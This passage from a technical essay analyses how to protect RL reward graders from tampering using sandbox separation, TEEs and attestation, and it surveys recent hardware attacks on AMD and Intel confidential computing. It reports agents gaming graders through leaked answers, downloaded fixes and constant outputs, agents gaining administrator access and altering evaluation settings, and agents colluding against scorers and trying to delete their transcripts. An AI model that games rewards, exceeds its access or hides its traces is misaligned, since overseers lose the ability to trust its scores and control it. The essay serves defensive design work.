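The agent cannot read the checker while working on the task, but the checker later runs in a sandbox where the agent had administrator rights, so any tool the agent altered there could affect the result. In BenchShield's terms, the protocol is strong on observation and weaker on authority. For tasks that involve changing a code repository, the same developers use a stronger method, extracting the agent's changes, applying them in a second, clean sandbox and running the tests there.

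The paper also reports that before training, 5.9% of 14,601 task environments failed their own starting test. Without this check, the trainer could have counted about 860 impossible tasks as the model's failures. The paper's experiments compare two ways of updating the model, so they don't measure how much cheating the protocol prevents.

*Avalon-M1*, published in November 2026, gives a fuller account of what happens when a model keeps looking for weaknesses. The company General Reasoning trained teams of agents in 147 environments and audited roughly 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. By the end, the developers had made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories for these environments.

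The most common problem was that an environment gave away part of its answer key, for example in feedback or an error message. The developers fixed this in 60 environments. A grader on a separate machine can leak answers this way even if the model never gains access to the machine.

Closing one route to cheating often shifted it to another. In one set of coding tasks, the developers removed later versions of the code from the sandbox because they contained the solutions. A later audit found that 24 of 66 sessions had downloaded the code or the fix from the internet. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. This is evidence that isolating one part of the reward path can be less effective than a count of past exploits suggests. It also shows that network restrictions can matter much more than they did in the BenchShield sample.

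Some exploits worked without breaching the separation between the grader and the model. One task asked for a program that could run code in a particular format, and the correct result for many of the test cases was an error. A program that always reported an error scored 75% as high as the best honest program, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. The solution was to change the scoring so that a constant answer earns about zero.

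Avalon-M1's developers trust nothing in the sandbox, but they rejected two designs that seem safer. The first would build and grade submissions on the server outside the sandbox. This would avoid any altered tools, but the agents' code would then run beside the reference answers, with network access. The second would run each submission under tight restrictions, which limit what it can do but cannot show whether it contains a hidden table of answers.

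The developers compromise by bringing hidden tests into the sandbox only for grading. A server outside the sandbox compares the sandbox's tools and graded files with a list it made at the start, and repeats the comparison before awarding credit. The developers acknowledge that an agent might hide its changes by replacing several tools in a coordinated way, though they have not seen this happen. The system's log of every command, which is kept outside the sandbox, would provide another way to catch such changes.

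### Infrastructure failures recorded as zeros

A grader can also damage training when nobody cheats. If a server runs out of memory and the system records a 0, the trainer treats the attempt as if the model had failed the task. Avalon-M1's developers warn that these false zeros bias learning, because some behaviours cause more system failures than others. They made fixes for failures that ended sessions in 49 environments.

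Suppose the model can solve the calendar task in two ways. A thorough approach tests many dates and is right 80% of the time, but overloads the server in 20% of attempts. A quick approach is right 70% of the time and overloads the server in 2%. If crashes are independent of whether the patch is correct, the average rewards are:

| Approach | Average if crashes count as 0 | Average if the trainer leaves crashes out |
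|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 × 0.8 = **0.64** | **0.80** |
| Quick | 0.7 × 0.98 = **0.69** | **0.70** |

False zeros would make training favour the quick approach even though it is less accurate. Collecting more attempts would not help, because they would all contain the same error. If both approaches crashed equally often, the zeros would still slow learning but would not reverse the ranking of the two approaches.

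The effect also appears in a single group of four attempts. If their rewards should be 1, 1, 0 and 0 but a crash changes the second to 0, that attempt's advantage falls from 1 to −0.58 and the update discourages a correct patch. Leaving out the crashed attempt avoids this.

However, discarding every attempt that crashes the grader gives the model a way to avoid a bad score, because a patch that would have failed could cause a crash instead. Avalon-M1's developers rejected a rule that would have stopped grading whenever a protective layer failed, because agents could have disabled that layer and turned every grade into an error. A reasonable precaution is to grade the saved patch again in a clean environment. A temporary server fault will usually disappear, whereas a crash caused by the patch will probably recur and can then count as a 0.

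### When the sandbox fails

Ordinary separation depends on the sandbox and the host. Atinafu and Cohen did not consider escapes from the operating system's controls, and BenchShield relies on the host to report accurately. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

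OpenAI also found that attempts to search for hidden files or evaluation code became more common during an earlier training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training then reinforced this behaviour. A developer may therefore end up with a model more inclined to test the boundary around its grader than it was when training began.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the cybersecurity evaluations in which the same incident began. Agents worked together to find ways to fool or tamper with the automated scorer. They also researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check them.

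### What a TEE or an attestation report would add

These experiments and training runs protected grading with clean copies, file permissions, hidden tests, outside checks and separate environments. None of the studies compared a grader with and without a TEE or attestation. The results are good evidence about a model confined to its sandbox, but little evidence about the other four parties who might interfere with a reward. Most of the table below is therefore inferred from how the technology works.

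| Party | Ordinary separation | What a TEE around the grader adds | What an attestation report adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confined model | Removes most known routes to the grader | Little, unless the model escapes | Little, though it can reveal an accidental use of old tests |
| Model that controls the grader's host | Fails once the model has reached the host | Protects the grader's memory and hidden tests | Reveals a replacement grader |
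| Administrator, or an intruder with the same access | Little, because they control both sides of the boundary | Stops them from editing scores in memory | Reveals a restart with other software, if somebody else runs the verifier |
| Person with physical access | Almost nothing | Makes an attack harder | Helps only while the chip's signing key is safe |
| Developer who misreports to an outsider | No evidence that the outsider can check | Can keep each side's secrets from the other | Identifies the code that ran on a particular machine |

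For a confined model, the developer should separate the grader before considering a TEE, because a TEE does not protect the programs inside it from one another. Putting the whole TMax sandbox into a TEE would leave the checker just as exposed to any tool the agent had changed. To protect the grader from the agent, the TEE has to contain only the grader.

A TEE is more useful if the model escapes and takes over the grader's host. Even then, the trainer needs a verifier that the model can't control. The model could still change rewards on the trainer's machine if it has reached that too.

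OpenAI's incident makes this kind of attack more plausible, but it does not show that a TEE would have stopped it. The agents reached secrets for the company's cloud systems as well as the cluster. A model that obtained the keys for approving graders could approve its own grader. A developer who wants protection from an escaped model should therefore keep those keys, the verifier and the grader on systems that do not share administrator accounts.

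The same precautions apply to human administrators, who may already have legitimate access to all of these systems. A trusted execution environment running independently approved code would at least force a dishonest administrator to attack the processor or recruit an approver.

Outsiders need attestation most when a developer may misreport, because they cannot inspect how the developer separates its graders from the model being trained. The closest real example is an August 2026 pilot by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished safety prompts. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), hardware attestation let AVERI and Google approve the code before the encrypted prompts and model weights entered Google's enclave. The prompts and weights stayed confidential during the evaluation,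 and only AVERI decrypted and graded its run.

The pilot shows that two organisations can use attestation to run a test without sharing their secrets. But it evaluated a finished model, and AVERI did the grading, whereas the developer would normally run the grader during training.

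## Which hardware and cryptographic assumptions remain

The processor that signs an attestation report is a root of trust, so a verifier has to assume that it works. Relying on it involves four assumptions, each of which supports different claims about a reward.

| Assumption | What it means for a grader | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The processor keeps the host out of the grader's memory and measures what it really loads. | The execution claim, and often the loaded-code claim |
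| Manufacturer keys and firmware | Only genuine chips can sign reports, and the maker's own firmware is sound. | The loaded-code claim, because an attacker can sign a report for any grader |
| Physical custody | Nobody hostile has opened the machine. | Both claims, on most current server processors |
| Signature scheme | Nobody can work out a private key from its public key. | Every claim that depends on a signature, on every machine that uses the scheme |

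Signed reward records depend on all four assumptions too, because the trainer learns from the report which key to accept. Since October 2025, researchers have shown that the first three can fail on commercial server processors.

### Chip design

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) shows that software alone can forge AMD SEV-SNP attestation reports. The attacker controls the host's virtual machine software and the motherboard's firmware, neither of which SEV-SNP is supposed to trust. On an EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 processor, the attack made an altered virtual machine report the launch measurement of an unaltered one, and it worked every time. A second attack switched on debug mode in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation, which let the host read and change its memory. This took an average of 1.59 milliseconds over 1,006 trials.

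An administrator could use the first result to run a grader that gives every patch a score of 1 and still present the approved grader's hash. With the second, the administrator could leave the approved grader in place and edit its scores after the trainer had checked the grader.

The researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting some Zen 5 products, but also lists updates for older server processors. It gives the firmware value that a verifier should require in an attestation report.

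| Processors | Minimum firmware value | AMD released the update |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 29, plus a flag for this fix | 2 December 2025 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 28 | 15 December 2025 |
| EPYC 9005 | 5 | 26 November 2025 |

AMD rates the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs administrator privileges. Lowering the score for that reason is reasonable for an ordinary server, but it makes less sense for attestation, which is meant to protect the grader from people who already have those privileges.

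*Mior* (2026) achieved much the same result in November by a different method. The attacker again needs control of the host and its firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card in the server. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers read and wrote a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, and made a malicious virtual machine's reports describe a harmless one. They tested one EPYC 9135 and consider the two previous generations potentially affected. The fix for Fabricked does not stop Mior. AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August but planned to give server makers the full platform update only in December, and they then have to pass it on to customers.

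While SEV-SNP is starting up, both attacks corrupt the table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. *RMPocalypse* (2025) does the same, and it worked on every AMD processor that supported SEV-SNP at the time. Three attacks on this table in 13 months suggest that even a fully patched machine is protected only against reported flaws.

*STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) showed that a malicious host could read and write memory inside a fully attested virtual machine. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that corrupts a protected program's stack pointer, which records where the program is working in memory. The attack needs simultaneous multithreading, which lets one processor core run two threads at once. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* announces fixes and rates the flaw low or medium, depending on the scoring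 system. SEV-SNP reports show whether multithreading is on, so a cautious verifier could refuse machines that use it.

Most of these attacks are on AMD's processors, but this is poor evidence that Intel's are safer, because AMD publishes enough documentation and source code for outsiders to find its mistakes. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to study Intel's equivalent check but found it infeasible because Intel keeps the mechanism secret. Google Project Zero looked for this kind of weakness in a review of TDX and found none, but it also named the lack of specifications and source code as a problem.

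### Manufacturer keys and firmware

Requiring a minimum firmware version helps only if a machine cannot misreport its version. AMD tries to ensure this by giving each version its own signing key. Every chip contains a secret root seed. In a simplified scheme with versions up to 10, the chip hashes this seed 10 − *v* times to get the secret for version *v*, then derives the signing key from that secret.

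Firmware at version 7 therefore receives the seed hashed three times. It can hash that value once more to get version 6's secret, but it would have to reverse the hash to get version 8's. So an intruder who takes over version 7 cannot sign a report as version 8.

Anyone with the root seed can calculate the secret for every firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed from an EPYC 7413, a processor from AMD's Milan generation (EPYC 7003 series). They could then forge valid reports for any firmware version, including versions the machine had never run. The attacker needs administrator control of the host and a way to replace the motherboard's firmware. The server's management controller can provide the latter, so the attack doesn't require physical access.

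The researchers reported the extraction to AMD in April 2026. AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack first exploits a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. That is not very reassuring for a verifier, because an attacker can reinstall old, vulnerable firmware, and the stolen seed defeats the version check that should expose this. A verifier that does not trust a host's operator should probably refuse all Milan processors.

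Each chip has its own seed, which limits the damage from stealing one. If the verifier accepts only listed grading machines, an intruder has to extract the seed from one of those, but if it accepts any genuine AMD processor, the intruder can extract a seed from a second-hand Milan server instead.

Attestation also depends on the manufacturer's other code, including microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor carries out each operation. In 2025, AMD disclosed that its processors improperly checked microcode signatures. An administrator could load malicious microcode and break the secrecy and integrity of a protected virtual machine. AMD fixed the check, and a virtual machine can confirm from its attestation report that the fix is active.

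TPMs have had a similar problem. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata*, published in August 2026, describes two flaws in the reference code that many manufacturers start from. Either flaw could let somebody with administrator access falsify a TPM's attestation key. The flaws affect the firmware TPMs in many AMD processors, including two server lines, and score 8.5 and 8.3 out of 10 for severity. On a grading machine without a TEE, an intruder could use a false key to sign the approved register value of 090, whatever software the machine had started. AMD has released updates, but a verifier should also consider whether certificates issued before the update can still be trusted.

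### Physical custody

Older versions of Intel's SGX, on personal computers, could protect up to 512 megabytes of memory and detect when somebody put old data back. Server versions can protect about a terabyte, but Intel gave up that detection to make this possible. The newer encryption also always produces the same encrypted text for the same data at the same address, so somebody watching the memory can recognise repeats. Two attacks have exploited these weaknesses.

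| | TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDRop (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Under $1,000, partly second-hand | $159 in parts |
| Access | The memory hardware and control of the host | One brief visit and control of the host |
| Main result on Intel | Steals the key behind a machine's attestation | Forges the launch measurement |
| Result on AMD | Steals a signing key from inside a protected virtual machine | Interferes with protected virtual machines |
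| Does the device have to stay in place? | No, once the attacker has the key | Yes |

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, took signing keys from Intel machines that Intel's own service rated "UpToDate". An attacker with a stolen key can sign a report for a TDX virtual machine that does not exist. The researchers also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, which let them pass the check while running GPU workloads without protection. A dishonest operator could do the same with a reward model, showing valid reports for the approved weights while an ordinary GPU computed the scores from different weights.

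Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues bought theirs second-hand and assembled it with tweezers and a soldering iron, so cost is no longer much of an obstacle, even for a hobbyist.

In DDRop, an active attack, De Meulemeester and colleagues built a small board that drops chosen memory writes, so the processor keeps using old data. They used it to give their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one. Their debug-mode attack on a victim's machine had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, and they then restored the original data so that the victim saw nothing wrong.

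TDX has an optional, stronger memory protection mode called cryptographic integrity. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that researchers showed the attack on a victim's machine only in the default mode. The forged launch measurement works in both modes. A developer can therefore use the stronger mode to protect an honest grader from an intruder, but it gives an outsider little protection against a cheating developer.

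The chip makers do not promise protection from such attacks. In response to TEE.fail, Intel (2025) confirmed that the attack applies to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, and that its products still do not cover physical attacks of this kind. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption. AMD also said it would not release fixes for an earlier physical attack, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. AMD sometimes does more than it promises. In August 2026, it offered updates for another attack that needs physical access (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, 2026).

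Users therefore have to rely on controlling who has physical access to the machine. Some TEE deployments have started to check that a processor is in a known data centre or on an approved list. These checks stop a stranger from joining with their own machine, but not a technician with access to the right rack or somebody who fits a device while the server is in transit. The data centre's operator usually supplies the evidence of location, so the verifier has to trust that operator too.

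A developer can strengthen custody with ordinary measures such as locked racks, two people for every repair, and photographs of the memory slots before a server enters service. Inspection is especially useful against DDRop because the attack's board has to stay in the machine. It is less useful against TEE.fail because an attacker could remove the equipment and keep using the stolen key. After any unexplained visit to a server, the safest course is to stop accepting that processor's key.

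### Leaks from a protected grader

Some attacks read information from a TEE without changing anything in it. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) recovered users' prompts to language models running in Intel TDX. A malicious host can observe which parts of memory a virtual machine uses, and the tokenizer uses different parts for different words. The tokenizer runs on the main processor before the model starts, so a confidential GPU does not prevent this. The attack needs software control of the host but no physical access, and it worked on all three Xeon generations tested.

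Intel's threat model excludes such leaks. The researchers notified Intel and several companies that rely on confidential computing, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in November 2025. They also built a tokenizer with a full 128,000-token vocabulary that accesses memory in the same pattern whatever the text, and found the slowdown acceptable.

On a grading machine, a host could use this attack to read the secret prompt of a model judge along with the patches. Somebody who knew the prompt could pass information about what the judge scores highly to the model being trained, but the judge would still compute its score correctly. A developer could reduce the exposure by storing the fixed part of the prompt as token IDs in an encrypted file, so that the tokenizer never processes it. Hornetz and colleagues did not try to recover test files or model weights, so the risk to those is harder to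 estimate.

*SKYFALL* describes an attack on AMD processors that lets privileged host software recover data that a protected virtual machine has left in the cache. The Hacker News reports that researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered register values and a disk-encryption key. They modified the test machine to pause when the key was exposed, but they say a real attacker could reach the same point with an existing tool. AMD lists a microcode fix dated 12 August and planned to send server makers the platform update in November.

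A stolen disk key could expose the hidden tests and the reward model's weights if the developer stores them on that disk. A stolen signing key would be worse, because an attacker could use it to sign false rewards without changing anything in the TEE. Attesting a hash tree for each training step would limit this damage.

### The signature scheme

AMD's processors sign SEV-SNP reports with ECDSA, a signature algorithm based on elliptic curves, as Shen and Qin describe. Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs also use forms of ECDSA. RSA, an older algorithm, appears in AMD's certificates and in many TPMs. Each algorithm relies on the assumption that nobody can solve a particular mathematical problem in a reasonable time. With ECDSA, an attacker who could solve it could calculate the private key from the public key in a chip's certificate.

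An attacker who could break one of the system's cryptographic algorithms would not need to control a host, visit a data centre or exploit a flaw in a chip. The consequences would depend on where the system uses that algorithm.

| Use | What an attacker could do if the algorithm failed |
|---|---|
| Signing attestation reports | Forge a report for any grader on any affected chip |
| Signing the manufacturer's certificates | Certify chips that do not exist |
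| Signing firmware | Load malicious firmware onto a genuine chip |
| Agreeing on encryption keys | Read hidden tests and weights from recorded traffic |
| Hashing code and records | Possibly substitute a different grader with the approved hash |

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that tests of unreleased models had led each company to flaws in part of the internet's cryptography. The flaws are mathematical, so even a perfect implementation would have them. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods, so the effect on attestation is unknown. The effect would be very serious if the findings made ECDSA keys practical to recover, but minor if they concern only algorithms that attestation does not use.

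The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which are meant to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. This is mildly reassuring about measurements because one of those standards, SLH-DSA, builds its signatures entirely from hash functions and can use SHA-256. A serious weakness in SHA-256 would probably weaken that standard too.

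NIST finished its first post-quantum signature standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in 2024. Their signatures are larger than ECDSA signatures, which usually take 64 or 96 bytes. An ML-DSA signature at the middle strength takes 3,309 bytes. For a training step with 16,384 signed rewards, switching to ML-DSA would increase the total signature size from at most 1.6 megabytes to about 54 megabytes, which is trivial for a training cluster.

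The difficult part of moving to post-quantum signatures is changing the chips. A grader could easily sign its rewards with ML-DSA, but the trainer gets the ML-DSA key it should accept from the attestation report. If the processor signs that report with ECDSA, an attacker who could forge ECDSA signatures would substitute their own key. The processor therefore has to sign its reports with a post-quantum algorithm, and every certificate above the report in the chain has to be signed with one too.

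The check on the processor's first firmware could be harder still to replace. On AMD's processors, permanent code carries out this check, so AMD cannot change the algorithm on chips it has already sold. Later firmware may be able to adopt a new signature scheme for reports, but the chain would still begin with the old scheme. A developer buying grading machines now should ask for post-quantum signatures at both stages, or for a delivery date if the maker cannot yet supply them.

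Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems earlier, but they do not mention attestation. Attestation could lag behind the rest of the migration because replacing a server's software does not replace the keys inside its processors.

Old reports can still be trusted after their signature scheme is broken if the developer prepares for it. Suppose someone learns to forge ECDSA signatures in 2028 and produces a false report dated 2026. If the developer put the hashes of all its genuine reports in a public log in 2026, and outsiders kept the log's final hash from that time, the false report's hash will be missing from the log. This check depends only on the hash function. A log can't protect secrets in the same way, because someone who recorded the encrypted weights and the key exchange today could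 decrypt the weights once the key-exchange algorithm is broken.

### Which party could use these attacks

| Party | Attacks within reach | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Confined model | None, until it escapes its sandbox | The sandbox, not the chip |
| Model that controls the grader's host | Software attacks and leaks | Chip design and firmware |
| Administrator, or an intruder with the same access | The same, and physical attacks for anyone who can also enter the data centre | Chip design and firmware |
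| Person with physical access | Physical attacks, usually with help from software on the host | Custody |
| Developer who misreports to an outsider | All of them, with unlimited time | Custody and manufacturer keys |

A confined model would first have to escape its sandbox, which is plausible. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) describes how researchers in a rented virtual machine read 127 gigabytes of the host's memory at the cloud company DigitalOcean. The flaw affected AMD systems that let customers run virtual machines inside virtual machines. Reading memory does not give control of the host, and the memory of a grader in a TEE on the same server would have been readable only in encrypted form. But a model could find passwords in the rest of the memory and use them to gain further access.

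A model that controls the host cannot attach a board to the memory unless it persuades a person to do so. It can run software-only attacks, and those on AMD have been reliable in the laboratory. Fabricked and Mior are less practical for an intruder who arrives halfway through a training run, because the intruder has to replace the motherboard's firmware and restart the server, which stops the grader. A trainer could treat any unplanned restart as suspicious and refuse rewards from that machine until a person has examined it.

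A capable model may be more dangerous than known attacks suggest. Anthropic's and OpenAI's researchers found their cryptographic weaknesses while testing models, and a model that can help find such weaknesses may also be able to find new flaws in chips. A developer who is worried about escape should give models in training no access to the firmware, documentation or test equipment for the machines that grade them. This takes very little effort, though it will not hide what is already public.

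An outsider who relies on a developer's reports is in the weakest position. The developer owns the machines and can open them in private, choose the processor model whose flaws are easiest to exploit, and keep old firmware for as long as the verifier accepts it. Patches do not help much because the developer, who is the party under suspicion, installs them. Schlüter and colleagues point out that disclosure is also a problem, because operators have to hear about a flaw before their customers do, even though the operators may be the attackers.

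Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models, which is reasonable when a company rents servers from a reputable cloud provider. But when a regulator wants evidence from a company about that company's own machines, the exclusion removes the main reason for attestation. A valid report then shows that the company either ran the approved grader or tampered with the hardware, which is far from proof that it ran the grader. Attestation still deters casual dishonesty, because tampering requires planning and leaves people who could testify about it.

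### Limiting the damage

A verifier should set a minimum firmware version for each processor model and raise it when a fix appears. It should also have a rule for rewards it has already accepted. A developer who grades on EPYC 9005 processors could find that every report from before 26 November 2025 came from firmware vulnerable to Fabricked. Those rewards may still be correct. If the developer kept the patches and logs, it can regrade a random sample on updated machines and compare the results.

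Using chips from two manufacturers protects against flaws that only one of them has. One grader could run on AMD and another on Intel, with the trainer accepting a reward only if both graders agree. If an intruder has an independent 10% chance of having a working attack on each chip, the chance of defeating both is 1%.

Grading every attempt twice doubles the computation, so a developer could send a random 5% of attempts to the second grader. Somebody who falsified 50 rewards on the first grader would have about a 92% chance of getting caught. The developer has to choose the sample after the first grader has signed its scores. Unit tests should give identical results on both machines, but the trainer needs to allow for small rounding differences when a reward model's score is close to the threshold.

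Using hardware from two manufacturers gives much less protection against physical attacks, because TEE.fail and DDRop both affect Intel and AMD. It also does not protect against a break of ECDSA as long as both companies use it for signatures.

A regulator who doubts the developer could instead keep the second grader in its own building. The developer would send the regulator a sample of patches with the encrypted tests and weights, and the regulator would compare the scores with the developer's signed records. For that sample, the regulator would no longer need to trust hardware the developer controls. But the developer would have to trust the grader's chip to keep the tests and weights secret from a regulator who can open the machine.
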